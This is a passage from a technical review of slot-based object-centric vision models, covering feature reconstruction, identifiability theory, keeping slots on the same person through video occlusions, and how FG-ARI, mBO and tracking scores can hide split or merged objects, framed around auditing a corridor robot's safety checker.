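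Locatello and colleagues expected Slot Attention to have trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, and later results confirmed this. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) found that it divided real photographs into patterns unrelated to their content. Even on synthetic scenes with realistic objects, it did only about as well as cutting the image into regular blocks. They suspected that the training target was the cause, because a model can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting the colours roughly right, without finding any objects.

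DINOSAUR keeps Slot Attention but, instead of pixels, reconstructs patch features from a pretrained network called DINO. If $h_j$ is the feature vector of patch $j$ and $y_j$ is the decoder's prediction from the slots, the loss is $\sum_j\lVert y_j-h_j\rVert^2$. Because these features vary little within an object, a slot doesn't have to store details such as folds and shadows.

Two further experiments support the explanation by showing that the improvement came mainly from the reconstruction target. When Seitzer and colleagues gave Slot Attention pretrained DINO features as input but still made it reconstruct pixels, the masks came out striped. When they trained the encoder from scratch and made the model reconstruct DINO features, the results were about as good as with a pretrained encoder. Features from three other pretraining methods worked about as well as DINO's.

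*Slot-RAE* (2026) still reconstructs features, using the newer DINOv3, and reports a mean overlap of 49.0% with individual objects on PASCAL VOC, the best of the unsupervised models it compares. In *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024) further trained the pretrained encoder itself to find objects. They also found that DINOSAUR's scores levelled off at about 8,000 training images when tested on photographs like those it had trained on, and at about 16,000 when tested on unfamiliar datasets. Recording more corridor video may therefore not help much.

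Patch features also limit the resolution of the masks. DINOSAUR's masks for photographs are 14 by 14 patches. If the camera has a 90-degree horizontal field of view, each patch covers a width equal to one seventh of the distance to the object. That is 14 cm at one metre and 71 cm at five metres, which is wider than most people. The higher-resolution model of Didolkar and colleagues has 37 patches per side, so each patch covers 5 cm and 27 cm at those distances.

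Slots can also lose information that the features contain. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) trained a simple classifier to judge from the features of two patches whether they belong to the same object. The classifier did this better than the slots for objects of every size, except that a fine-tuned slot model did better on large ones.

### What decides where an object ends

A nurse pushing a trolley can be counted as one moving thing, as two objects, or as a dozen if the hands, wheels and stethoscope are included. Jia and colleagues call the notion of an object in natural scenes ambiguous, and Didolkar and colleagues add that a model has no clear line between objects and background either. People who label images decide what counts as an object by convention, but in a slot model this depends on three choices that designers usually make for other reasons.

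Seitzer and colleagues found that the number of slots affected whether objects stayed whole or split into parts, and that a fixed number was often unsuitable. They used seven slots on COCO, a dataset whose photographs often contain dozens of objects, so many objects had to share a slot. In the corridor, a model with seven slots cannot give each of eight visitors a separate slot, however well it is trained. When only one nurse is in view, the model has more slots than it needs and may split her among several of them. Didolkar and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by choosing a number to suit each dataset, but a robot that moves between empty and crowded corridors cannot choose a suitable number in advance.

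The decoder matters as much. Seitzer and colleagues tried an MLP, which decodes each slot separately and combines the results with masks, and a transformer, which predicts the patches one after another using all the slots at once. The "instance" column below gives the mBO measured against a separate true mask for each object. The "class" column gives the mBO when all objects of the same kind share one true mask.

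| Dataset | Decoder | mBO, instance | mBO, class | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | MLP | 39.5% | 40.9% | 0.33 |
| PASCAL VOC | Transformer | 44.0% | 51.2% | 0.17 |
| COCO | MLP | 27.7% | 30.9% | 0.31 |
| COCO | Transformer | 31.6% | 39.7% | 0.16 |

The transformer gains most in the class column because it tends to put similar objects into one slot. Seitzer and colleagues found that the MLP separates individuals better, and its higher ARI scores support this finding. The transformer still scores higher in the instance column, probably because its masks fit more tightly. Someone choosing a decoder by reconstruction error or mBO would pick the transformer, and two nurses standing together would then be more likely to share a slot. If the alarm uses a rule about centres, this merging can prevent it from going off.

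The third choice is the training loss. A loss on colours favours regions of one colour, and a loss on patch features favours regions of one kind. If a model learns from video, movement can also help define objects, so the nurse and her trolley may share a slot. None of these losses includes the fact that the rule protects people but not trolleys.

One response is to represent parts and wholes explicitly. *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) describes objects as graphs of parts and combines the parts into wholes step by step. A checker could then measure distance from the nearest part and still count one person. But without labels, the algorithm has to infer from the images which parts form a person.

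### When theory guarantees one slot per object

The theorem of Brady and colleagues gives conditions that would remove the ambiguity. It assumes that images satisfy compositionality (each pixel depends on at most one object) and irreducibility (no object's pixels split into groups that share no information).

Irreducibility has an exact form. For a set of pixels $S$, let $J_S$ be the matrix that records how those pixels respond to small changes in the object's properties. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which the pixels can vary. An object is irreducible if, for every division of its pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$,

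$$\mathrm{rank}\,J_{S_1\cup S_2}<\mathrm{rank}\,J_{S_1}+\mathrm{rank}\,J_{S_2}$$

Suppose a nurse has three properties: her position, the colour of her tunic and the colour of her trousers. The tunic's pixels depend on her position and the tunic's colour, so their rank is 2. The trousers' pixels also have rank 2, but the combined rank is 3 because both depend on her position. Since 3 is less than 2 + 2, the tunic and trousers don't count as separate objects. A trolley standing by itself shares no properties with her. It has its own position and colour, so its rank is 2. Her rank is 3 and their combined rank is 5, so they count as two objects. But if the trolley appears only when she is pushing it, always at the same distance, the two share a position and the definition counts them as one object.

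The proof relies on the model having exactly as many numbers as the scene has properties, while still being able to recover the whole scene. If one slot represented the nurse's tunic and part of the trolley, and another represented her trousers, both would have to store her position, and the model has no room to store it twice. Several slots can't contribute to the same pixels either, because the theorem requires the decoder to be compositional too. The only remaining arrangement is one slot for each object.

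Models in use don't meet these conditions. Their slots are usually larger than necessary. Brady and colleagues tested Slot Attention and two other models, using 16 numbers per slot for objects with five properties, and found signs that slots also stored information about other objects. The usual decoder also rescales its masks, which lets every slot influence every pixel.

Reflections and fully hidden people are not the only ways in which the corridor breaks the conditions:

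- The floor in a nurse's shadow depends on the floor and on her position, so those pixels belong to two objects. Overlapping shadows add a third.
- Where one person partly hides another, the pixels along the edge depend on both. Brady and colleagues note that their theory does not yet fully cover this case.
- A visitor may put down a bag, or a patient may get out of a wheelchair. While they are together they may count as one object, and afterwards as two.
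- If two people look exactly alike, exchanging them leaves the image unchanged, so nothing in it can show which is which.

Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, require only that the image be a sum of separate images, one for each object, and that each depend on its object's properties in a sufficiently nonlinear way. Their result holds even if some of the objects' properties are strongly correlated in the training scenes. But they say it does not cover the rescaled masks of practical decoders, scenes with indistinguishable objects, or a varying number of objects.

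To handle combinations of objects missing from the training scenes, *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* also uses an additive decoder and adds a training step. This step mixes slots from different images, decodes them into a new image, and trains the encoder to recover the same slots from it. For example, the encoder could be trained on a nurse beside a hospital bed even if no image in the training set showed the two together.

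*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general result so far. Its theorem allows objects to affect how other objects look, as long as the parts of a single object interact in more complex ways than separate objects do. The two 2023 theorems on compositional and additive images are special cases. According to the paper, such images can contain only trivial interactions, as between objects that do not hide one another. The new theorem allows somewhat richer interactions, such as reflections. The proof covers interactions only up to a fixed level of complexity, and the experiments use synthetic images of simple shapes.

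In those experiments that used Slot Attention as the encoder, replacing a decoder that draws each slot separately with a transformer decoder hardly changed how well the slots grouped pixels by object (97.0% against 95.4%). But a score for how much each pixel depends on a single slot fell from 95.3% to 63.1%. The masks can therefore look right even when changing one person's slot also alters another person's pixels.

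An auditor can measure this directly on a trained model. Brady and colleagues (in the 2023 paper) define a quantity they call compositional contrast:

$$C=\sum_{n}\sum_{i<j}\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat{x}_n}{\partial s_i}\right\rVert\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat{x}_n}{\partial s_j}\right\rVert$$

For each pixel $n$ and each pair of slots, the contrast multiplies the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to the other, then sums the products. The sum is zero only if no pixel depends on more than one slot. In tests, models with low contrast and low reconstruction error generally came closest to one slot per object. The contrast at each pixel would show where two slots overlap in a corridor image. It would not reveal that two nurses share one slot, because their pixels depend only on that slot.

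## Keeping each slot on the same object through a video

Suppose the corridor camera takes ten pictures a second, and Slot Attention divides each one perfectly, with one slot for nurse A and another for nurse B. Slots have no fixed order, so if Slot Attention starts each picture from new random slots, A's slot number can change from one picture to the next. The basic one-metre rule still works, but we need to know which slot is hers in each picture to estimate her speed or check earlier predictions about her.

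Some mechanism must therefore match each slot in one frame to the slot for the same object in the next. Matching by position fails when two people cross paths, and matching by appearance fails when they wear the same uniform. Neither works while a person is hidden behind a trolley, and position is also unreliable if a nurse leaves through one door and returns through another.

### Starting each frame from the previous one

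SAVi, which Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts each frame with the slots of the frame before. If $S_{t-1}$ is the previous set of slots and $h_t$ holds the features of the new frame, then

$$Q_t=P(S_{t-1}),\qquad S_t=C(h_t,Q_t)$$

The predictor $P$, usually a small transformer, adjusts the previous frame's slots to allow for movement. Slot Attention, written $C$, then updates them from the new frame. A slot that held A starts out resembling her, so Slot Attention tends to assign her patches to it again, and the slot's number can serve as her identifier.

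SAVi learned from optical flow, which records how each pixel moves between frames. It also used hints in the first frame, such as the rough location of each object. In the corridor, somebody would have to supply those hints, and a nurse who stepped out of a doorway later would have none. Three successors reduced these needs or worked around them:

- SAVi++ (2022) added depth information and handled real driving scenes.
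- STEVE (2022) replaced the simple decoder with a transformer and learned from the video alone.
- VideoSAUR (2023) learned to predict, for each patch, how similar its features would be to those of every patch in a later frame. If a nurse moves left, her patches all find their best matches further left, so the task favours grouping them together.

These methods are now mainly of historical interest. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared them on MOVi-C, a set of computer-generated videos of everyday objects. It computed FG-ARI, the adjusted Rand index without background pixels, over all frames of a video together, so the score drops when a slot switches objects. SAVi scored 22.2%, STEVE 36.1%, VideoSAUR 64.8%, and the paper's own method, SlotContrast, 69.3%.

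SlotContrast keeps SAVi's basic design. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) describes the standard approach as recurrent slot updates, a predictor, and training losses that tie slots together over time. The predictor may be the weakest of these parts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Video Slot Attention Queries from Random Slot-Feature Pairs* that tracking improved when they removed the predictor and passed the old slots on unchanged. Their replacement, RandSF.Q, also uses the new frame to adjust the slots. So an auditor can't assume that the predictor inside a slot tracker has learned how people move.

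### The SlotContrast loss

SlotContrast adds a loss that directly rewards a slot for staying similar to itself. Let $s_t^{i,j}$ be slot $i$ of video $j$ at frame $t$. The loss for that slot is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^{i,j},\,s_t^{i,j})/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{(k,b)\neq(i,j)}\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^{i,j},\,s_t^{k,b})/\tau\bigr)}$$

- The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
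- The numerator compares the slot with itself one frame later. Greater similarity lowers the loss.
- The denominator compares it with every other slot $k$ in every video $b$ of the training batch. Greater similarity there raises the loss.
- The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

Training averages $\ell_{i,j}$ over all slots, multiplies the average by a fixed weight, and adds it to the loss for reconstructing patch features.

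Suppose a video has two slots, holding objects A and B, and $\tau=0.1$. If A's slot has a similarity of 0.9 to itself in the next frame and 0.3 to B's slot, the loss is $-(9-3)=-6$. If the objects swap slots in the next frame, the loss is $+6$. The loss can be negative because the published formula leaves the slot's own pair out of the denominator. The more common form includes that pair and would give 0.002 and 6.002. Both forms push the slots in the same direction.

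Now suppose A and B wear the same uniform, and the similarities are 0.9 and 0.85. The loss is $-0.5$ if each slot stays on the same object and $+0.5$ if the slots swap. Swapping raises the loss by 1 instead of 12, so training discourages it much less.

If the loss compared slots only within one video, a model could keep it low by giving its slots very different starting vectors, without using the picture. Comparing slots across videos prevents this because all videos in a batch share the same starting vectors. Slot 1 in one video would look like slot 1 in the others, which would raise the loss. On MOVi-C, Manasyan and colleagues measured an FG-ARI of 49.7% without any contrastive loss, 54.8% with comparisons inside each video, and 69.3% with comparisons across the batch.

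The loss compares only neighbouring frames, and the usual training clips are four frames long. At the corridor camera's ten frames a second, a clip lasts less than half a second, which is too short for a nurse to pass behind a trolley and reappear. In a test limited to objects that disappeared completely, SlotContrast reached a mean best overlap of 21%, compared with 16% for a version without the contrastive loss.

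### Why a slot leaves a hidden object

Part of the problem is that step 4 of Slot Attention rescales each slot's shares. When a trolley hides A, her slot gets only a small share of any patch, perhaps 0.05 of each of four patches on the trolley. Rescaling turns each of those shares into 0.25, so the slot receives a full-strength update from the trolley. After a few frames the slot describes the trolley, and when A reappears, a different slot may describe her.

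Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, show this happening to a kayaker who disappears behind his capsized boat. His slot moves to the hull, and a different slot represents him when he reappears. They also point to a second cause. In the decoder, every slot contributes at least slightly to every patch, so training encourages a hidden object's slot to help reconstruct whatever is still visible.

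### Separating appearance from identity

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, address the rescaling and also a conflict between the two losses. To reconstruct a frame, a slot must record A's current pose and lighting. To satisfy the contrastive loss, it should change as little as possible. Their model therefore gives each slot two vectors, a local state $\ell_t$ for the current appearance and an identity state $e_t$ for what persists. For each frame it does the following:

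1. It forms a query by adding the old identity state to an estimate of the object's current appearance, which a small transformer computes from the old local state and the new frame.
2. It computes the usual shares $A_{ji}$ and rescaled weights $W_{ji}$ of Slot Attention, but replaces each weight with $W_{ji}\sqrt{A_{ji}}$ and doesn't rescale again.
3. It uses these weights to sum the patch values into the new local state.
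4. A gated recurrent unit then updates the identity state from the local state.

Step 2 weakens the updates of slots that have lost their object. If a slot's share is 0.05 on every patch, its weights now add up to only 0.22. If a slot's share is 0.9 on the patches it covers, its weights still add up to about 0.95.

The reconstruction loss trains the local state, while the contrastive loss and a second reconstruction task train the identity state without altering the local state. When Tran and colleagues let the identity losses alter the local state too, FG-ARI on MOVi-C fell from 67.6% to 60.2%.

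Tran and colleagues also tested their method on 53 MOVi-C videos in which an object disappeared completely and came back. Their method reached an FG-ARI of 70.1%, compared with 65.0% for RandSF.Q and 64.4% for SlotContrast. The gain is modest, and they still list severe long-term occlusion as an open problem.

*Rethinking Object-Centric Representations for Video Dynamics Modeling* (Wei, Nejjar and Fink, 2026) proposes STAITUS, which divides the slot differently, with one part for appearance and another for position and scale. The consistency loss applies only to appearance, so it doesn't penalise a nurse's slot when she walks across the picture. STAITUS also encourages slots to occupy separate areas within each frame, and a gate adjusts the number of active slots to the complexity of the scene. Wei and colleagues report substantially better segmentation and tracking than earlier methods on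 synthetic and real videos.

There is independent evidence that the consistency loss can damage information about position. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model with separate appearance and position parts. A simple readout from the position part explained 94% of the variation in an object's position when the loss applied only to appearance, but 69% when it applied to the whole slot. Objects returned to their old slots about equally often in both versions, so a test of identity alone would have missed this damage, which would affect a checker that reads distances from slots.

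One doubt about STAITUS is that ordinary DINO patch features contain information about where a patch lies in the image, so an appearance vector computed from them also contains information about position. iSEE uses a version of DINOv2 without that positional input.

The gate in STAITUS is attractive for a corridor that may contain one person or eight, but it needs a separate test. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AdaSlot and MetaSlot, two earlier methods for choosing the number of slots, judge each slot by the current frame. In a single frame, a hidden nurse looks the same as an absent one, so these methods drop her slot.

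### A wrong grouping can also be stable

No term in the contrastive loss refers to an object. A slot that always covers A and B together, or only the left half of a trolley, can be as similar from frame to frame as a slot that covers only A, so the loss helps preserve these mistakes.

An experiment by Tran and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. They removed the second reconstruction task, leaving the contrastive loss as the only direct training signal for the identity states. The slots became more consistent over the whole picture, with the adjusted Rand index including background pixels rising from 68.6% to 74.4%, the highest of any version. But they became much worse at covering objects, with FG-ARI falling from 67.6% to 43.9% and mean best overlap from 28.9% to 19.2%.

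Wei and colleagues describe a similar outcome in models that apply the loss to the entire slot. Slots settle on parts of the scene that don't move, such as the background, because that is an easy way to stay consistent. In a corridor, they would track the floor and walls best. Moving objects break up across several slots or swap between them.

### Counting identity switches

With labelled video, an auditor can count switches by checking which slot owns each person before and after an interruption. Paudel and colleagues define the owner of object $j$ at frame $t$ as

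$$\omega_t(j)=\arg\max_k\sum_n A_{t,k,n}\,\phi^j_{t,n}$$

where $A_{t,k,n}$ is slot $k$'s share of patch $n$, and $\phi^j_{t,n}$ is the fraction of that patch that the object visibly covers. Their measure, same-slot return, is the percentage of full occlusions after which an object has the same owner as before. It compares the last frame before the occlusion and the first frame after it in which at least half the object is visible. Nobody has to label the object's position while it is hidden, which makes the test fairly cheap to run on new corridor video.

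Most papers instead report scores over whole videos. One is IDF1, which first pairs each true object with one slot for the entire video, then computes

$$\mathrm{IDF1}=\frac{2\times\text{correctly identified detections}}{\text{true detections}+\text{model detections}}$$

Suppose A is visible in 300 frames, and the model finds her in all of them but puts her in a different slot for the last 30. IDF1 is $2\times270/600$, or 90%. If the same single switch happens halfway through, IDF1 is 50%. The score reflects how long A was in the wrong slot, not how often she switched. HOTA, another common score, combines detection accuracy with the accuracy of linking detections over time, and it also averages over all frames.

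Such averages can hide a serious failure to keep slots on the same objects. On LA-CATER, a set of computer-generated videos in which cones cover objects and carry them around, SlotContrast had an FG-ARI of 94.2% but a same-slot return of only 32.2%. When Paudel and colleagues added a rule that freezes a slot while its object is hidden, same-slot return rose to 77.6%, while FG-ARI rose only to 94.5% and HOTA over all objects only from 87.8% to 89.5%. The test cases were deliberately chosen to favour occlusions during which the object moved, so the 32.2% should not be taken as the rate for ordinary video. However, these are also the cases in which a robot most needs to know which object has reappeared.

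Low tracking scores can also mislead, because IDF1 and HOTA count a detection only if its mask overlaps the object well enough. On YouTube-VIS, a set of real videos, Dual-State Slot Attention had an IDF1 of 28.7%, compared with 14.8% for RandSF.Q and 8.7% for SlotContrast. Poor masks may account for much of the difference between 28.7% and a perfect score. On MOVi-C, Dual-State Slot Attention led RandSF.Q by 0.8 points, much less than the variation between training runs.

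The same-slot return test also misses some failures. If one slot covers both A and B before and after they pass behind a trolley, the test records two successes. It also doesn't detect swaps between people who stay partly visible, or anything the slot does during the occlusion. An auditor could count the slots that own more than one person in the frames the test uses, and check ownership in every frame where two people are close together.

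### Long occlusions and look-alikes

Two methods from 2026 try to preserve a slot while its object is out of sight. The one by Nguyen and colleagues, Temporal Slot Activation (TSA), gives each slot a score $g_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates it by

$$s_t=g_t\,\tilde{s}_t+(1-g_t)\,s_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde{s}_t$ is the slot that ordinary Slot Attention would produce. A score near 0 leaves the old slot almost unchanged and also removes it from the decoder. Both effects matter. On OVIS, a set of crowded real videos with heavy occlusion, HOTA was 7.4% with neither, 21.2% with the protected update alone and 39.4% with both.

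iSEE instead compares the attention a slot receives with the highest value it has received so far in the video. If attention around the object's last position drops below half of that maximum, the model freezes the slot's appearance. A small network continues to estimate the hidden object's position, having learned from where objects reappear. The slot becomes active again when its attention anywhere in the picture exceeds 90% of the maximum.

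The table gives same-slot return on LA-CATER for occlusions of different lengths.

| Time hidden | SlotContrast, fixed camera | iSEE, fixed camera | SlotContrast, moving camera | iSEE, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–1.0 s | 63.4% | 95.1% | 30.2% | 82.0% |
| 1.0–2.1 s | 27.3% | 86.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| 2.1–4.2 s | 20.4% | 91.8% | 12.1% | 75.8% |
| 4.2 s or more | 23.9% | 77.5% | 13.7% | 64.2% |

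The corridor robot's camera moves, so the last two columns apply to it. The models have 11 slots, so picking one at random would succeed about 9% of the time. SlotContrast does little better than that once an object has been out of sight for a second. iSEE does much better, but it still loses more than a third of the objects hidden for over four seconds.

Results on real video are weaker. On KITTI driving scenes, iSEE returned cars to their old slots after 15 of 31 occlusions (48.4%) and SlotContrast after 9 (29.0%), while a tracker trained on labelled boxes and identities succeeded after 27 (87.1%). With so few occlusions, iSEE's true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 65%. On OVIS, TSA's IDF1 was 38.9% for objects that never disappeared and 22.0% for those hidden for more than 20 frames. No earlier slot method in that comparison exceeded 2.6% on either group.

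Objects that look alike can still cause tracking errors. Paudel and colleagues show slots that switch to a similar object during an occlusion, and frozen slots that become active on another object before their own has returned. Hospital uniforms make such errors more likely. Under iSEE's rule for reactivating slots, the slot of a nurse who leaves for good stays frozen until something matches it closely enough, which may well be the next nurse in the same uniform.

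### Signals that a checker could use

Both methods give each slot a number in every frame, which a checker could read while the robot is driving. In example videos, TSA's score falls almost to zero when an object disappears and rises again when it returns. iSEE's attention ratio behaves similarly. Dual-State Slot Attention provides a less direct signal, a local state that shrinks when the slot has no good match.

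These numbers help detect when someone may be hidden. If a person's slot becomes inactive in the middle of the corridor, the checker should keep her on the list of people. It can treat her as still near her last position and widen the area to avoid as time passes.

None of these numbers estimates the probability that a slot is still on the right person. TSA's training penalises scores between 0 and 1, which pushes uncertain cases towards 0 or 1. A low score can also mean that the model does not need the slot. When iSEE's slot moves to a look-alike, its attention can recover just as it would if the right person had returned, so the signal looks normal when the error occurs.

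To calibrate a confidence signal, an auditor would have to record the score at each reappearance and measure how often slots with that score are on the right person. The test set should include people in matching uniforms. The auditor can also check for implausible speeds, since a slot that jumps three metres in a tenth of a second has probably switched to another person. This check fails when slots swap between people walking shoulder to shoulder, because neither slot has to jump far.

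## Measuring how often slots split or merge objects in real video

A slot can follow nurse A through an entire video but cover only her left half, or cover both her and her trolley. To measure how often this happens, researchers run a model on labelled video and compare its masks with hand-drawn ones. Most papers on slots in video report two scores, FG-ARI and mBO. Neither is an error rate, so it takes some arithmetic to work out what they imply about splitting and merging.

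### The two usual scores on eight pixels

FG-ARI works on pairs of foreground pixels. Let $N$ be the number of such pairs. In $A$ of them both pixels belong to the same object, in $B$ both belong to the same slot, and in $S$ both conditions hold. Then

$$\text{FG-ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{(A+B)/2-AB/N}$$

The term $AB/N$ is the value of $S$ to expect from a random grouping with slots of the same sizes.

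For a set $G$ of true objects $g$ and slot masks $m_k$, mean best overlap (mBO) is

$$\text{mBO}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_k\frac{|g\cap m_k|}{|g\cup m_k|}$$

The fraction is the intersection-over-union (IoU). Suppose an image contains two objects of four pixels each. Its eight foreground pixels form 28 pairs, and in 12 of them both pixels belong to the same object.

| What the slots do | $S$ | $A$ | $B$ | FG-ARI | mBO |
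|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot for each object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Two slots share one object, half each | 8 | 12 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| One slot covers both objects | 12 | 12 | 28 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One slot for each object, plus ten background pixels each | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.29 |

In the second row, the slots cover 4, 2 and 2 pixels, so they contain 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 pairs. The chance term is 12 × 8 / 28 = 3.43, and FG-ARI is 4.57 / 6.57 = 0.70. The intact object has an overlap of 1 and the split object has an overlap of 0.5, which gives an mBO of 0.75. In the third row, the chance term equals $S$, so FG-ARI is 0.

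In the last row, SlotContrast has an FG-ARI of 82.9% but an mBO of only 29.2% on MOVi-E, a set of computer-generated videos with up to 23 objects per scene. A mask that contained its whole object and had an overlap score of 29.2% would be 3.4 times as large as the object. Some of the gap between the two scores probably comes from small objects and coarse patches, but FG-ARI would not show masks spilling into the background.

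Merging lowers FG-ARI much more than splitting does in the table because the example has only two objects. With ten equal objects of many pixels each, splitting every object in half gives an FG-ARI of 0.64, and merging the ten into five pairs gives 0.62. The mBO is 0.5 in both cases. An auditor with only the FG-ARI and mBO scores could not tell a model that splits every person in half from one that merges people in pairs, although merging is far more dangerous under a rule about centres.

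In video, identity switches also lower FG-ARI. If the two four-pixel objects have perfect masks in two frames but swap slots in between, the score is −0.07. A low score can therefore come from splitting, merging or identity switches. Large objects also dominate the score. A nurse who takes up ten times as many pixels as a colleague further away contributes about a hundred times as many pixel pairs.

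With a single labelled object, the score is 0 if even one pixel of the object falls in a second slot. If one slot covers the whole object, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually counts as 1, even if that slot also covers the rest of the picture. To show how scores can mislead, Tran and colleagues constructed a case in which one slot covers an entire image, with an FG-ARI of 1.0 and an mBO of 0.147. They also list an ARI of 0.857 with the background included, where the standard formula would give 0. Running the eight-pixel case through any scoring software is a useful check before relying on its output.

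### Direct counts on YouTube-VIS

Moon, Seong and Heo (2026) counted split objects more directly in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*. They compared SlotContrast with their own method, SlotCurri, on 210 real videos from YouTube-VIS 2021, each up to 76 frames long. Both models had seven slots.

| Measure | SlotContrast | SlotCurri |
|---|---|---|
| FG-ARI | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| mBO | 33.7% | 35.5% |
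| Objects that some slot matches with IoU ≥ 0.3 | 48.0% | 52.2% |
| Objects that some slot matches with IoU ≥ 0.5 | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Objects that some slot matches with IoU ≥ 0.7 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Slots per detected object (threshold 0.5) | 1.38 | 1.26 |

The three rows on matched objects give object identification recall. At a threshold $\rho$, this is the share of true objects, counted frame by frame, that at least one slot overlaps with an IoU of $\rho$ or more. Identity switches don't affect it. For roughly seven objects in ten, even the better model has no slot that reaches an IoU of 0.5.

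The models do not necessarily overlook the 70% of objects that fall below the threshold. An object also falls below it when it is split into three equal parts, its slot spills too far into the background, or it shares a slot with something larger. Moon and colleagues describe the measure as independent of splitting, but that holds only for mild cases. An object split into two clean halves passes because each half has an IoU of exactly 0.5, but one split into three clean thirds fails. Recall therefore counts a nurse split into clean thirds as a miss, just like a nurse merged into the wall's slot, even though the split nurse could still set off the alarm.

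The last row uses a different test. A slot counts as representing an object if at least half of the *slot's* area lies inside it:

$$\frac{|m_k\cap g|}{|m_k|}\ge 0.5$$

The measure is the average number of such slots per object, excluding objects with none. A tiny slot on a nurse's shoe would count, although its IoU with the nurse is close to zero. An object can therefore be "detected" here without being "matched" in the rows above, so the average of 1.38 slots applies to detected objects, not to the 24.9% of objects that are matched.

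An average of 1.38 slots per detected object means at most 38% of those objects are split, since each split object adds at least one extra slot. If split objects averaged three slots, the share would be 19%. For SlotCurri, the upper limit is 26%. The average excludes objects whose slots lie mostly on the background, and Moon and colleagues note that the remaining set of objects can differ between models.

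### The merging count

Moon and colleagues also report the average number of true objects per slot, counting an object as belonging to a slot if their IoU reaches a set threshold. A value of 1 would mean no merging. The average is 1.21 for SlotContrast and 1.18 for SlotCurri at a threshold of 0.5, and 1.19 and 1.15 at 0.7.

In a single frame, the values at 0.7 are impossible under that definition. If an object $g_1$ has an IoU above one half with a mask $m$, then

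$$|g_1\cap m|>\tfrac12\,|g_1\cup m|\ge\tfrac12\,|m|$$

so the object fills more than half of the mask. A second object that doesn't overlap the first cannot also fill more than half. At exactly 0.5 there is one exception, two equal objects that together fill the mask, as in the third row of the eight-pixel table. At 0.7 every matched slot has exactly one object, and the average has to be 1.

The published text doesn't explain the higher values. The count may run over whole videos, so that a slot covering one deer early on and another later counts as holding two. The measure would then include identity switches. Or the code may divide by the object's area instead of the union, so that a slot covering two whole objects counts both. An auditor could check the public code. Until someone does, the figures can't be used as a merging rate, and they only weakly support the claim that SlotCurri reduces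 merging as well as splitting.

A simple alternative reuses the owner from the test for identity switches, which is the slot that holds most of a person's visible pixels. A person counts as merged if another person has the same owner, and splitting is measured by the share of the person's pixels outside the owner. In the eight-pixel case, both objects count as merged (100%) when one slot covers them, and the split object has half its pixels outside its owner. An auditor should also record how much of the owner's area lies on the person, to catch people absorbed by the background.

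### Why spare slots split objects

Reconstruction generally improves with more slots, so training encourages a model to use all its slots, and spare ones tend to represent parts of objects.

Moon and colleagues tested this on MOVi-C, where a scene has up to ten objects, by changing the number of slots.

| Slots | SlotContrast, FG-ARI | SlotContrast, mBO | SlotCurri, FG-ARI | SlotCurri, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
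| 7 | 74.9% | 27.9% | 78.7% | 27.8% |
| 11 | 69.3% | 32.7% | 77.6% | 32.8% |
| 15 | 61.8% | 31.2% | 74.8% | 33.9% |

SlotContrast's FG-ARI falls by 13 points when the number of slots rises from 7 to 15, while SlotCurri's falls by only 4. But both models have their best FG-ARI with seven slots, which are too few to separate every object in the fullest scenes, and their mBO is lowest at that setting. Choosing the number of slots by FG-ARI would therefore force merging in crowded scenes.

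### Adding slots during training

SlotCurri starts training with two slots and adds more later, so that the model first learns a coarse division of the scene. On YouTube-VIS it goes from two slots to three after 10% of training and to seven after 25%. To decide where the new slots should go, it computes how much of the reconstruction error each slot is responsible for:

$$\delta_k=\sum_p \alpha_k(p)\,e(p)$$

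Here $e(p)$ is the error at position $p$, and $\alpha_k(p)$ is the weight of slot $k$ in the decoder's output there. The method adds slots by copying existing ones in proportion to $\delta_k$. If three slots account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the error, their shares of four new slots are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which round to 2, 1 and 1. The method copies the learned starting vectors that all videos share. It moves each copy a short way in a random direction, further if the original has no close neighbours, so that the copy can take over a different part of the region.

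SlotCurri also has a second reconstruction loss, which compares local structure and so favours sharp boundaries. After training, it processes each video forwards and then backwards, and takes its masks from the backward pass.

Moon and colleagues added these parts one at a time, starting from their own reproduction of SlotContrast, which scored 36.1% FG-ARI. Adding slots with random starting values raised this to 38.8%, and placing them by reconstruction error raised it to 42.6%. The structural loss brought it to 43.6% and the backward pass to 44.8%. A robot cannot run the backward pass over a video still in progress, so 43.6% is the more relevant figure for the corridor. Running backwards over only the last two frames gave 43.8%, and over the last three gave 43.9%.

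The FG-ARI improvement is well outside the variation between runs, but the mBO improvement, from 33.7% to 35.5%, is not. Higher recall at all three thresholds is better evidence that SlotCurri did not just replace splitting errors with merging errors. An object that shares a slot with a larger one has a low IoU, so widespread new merging should have lowered recall.

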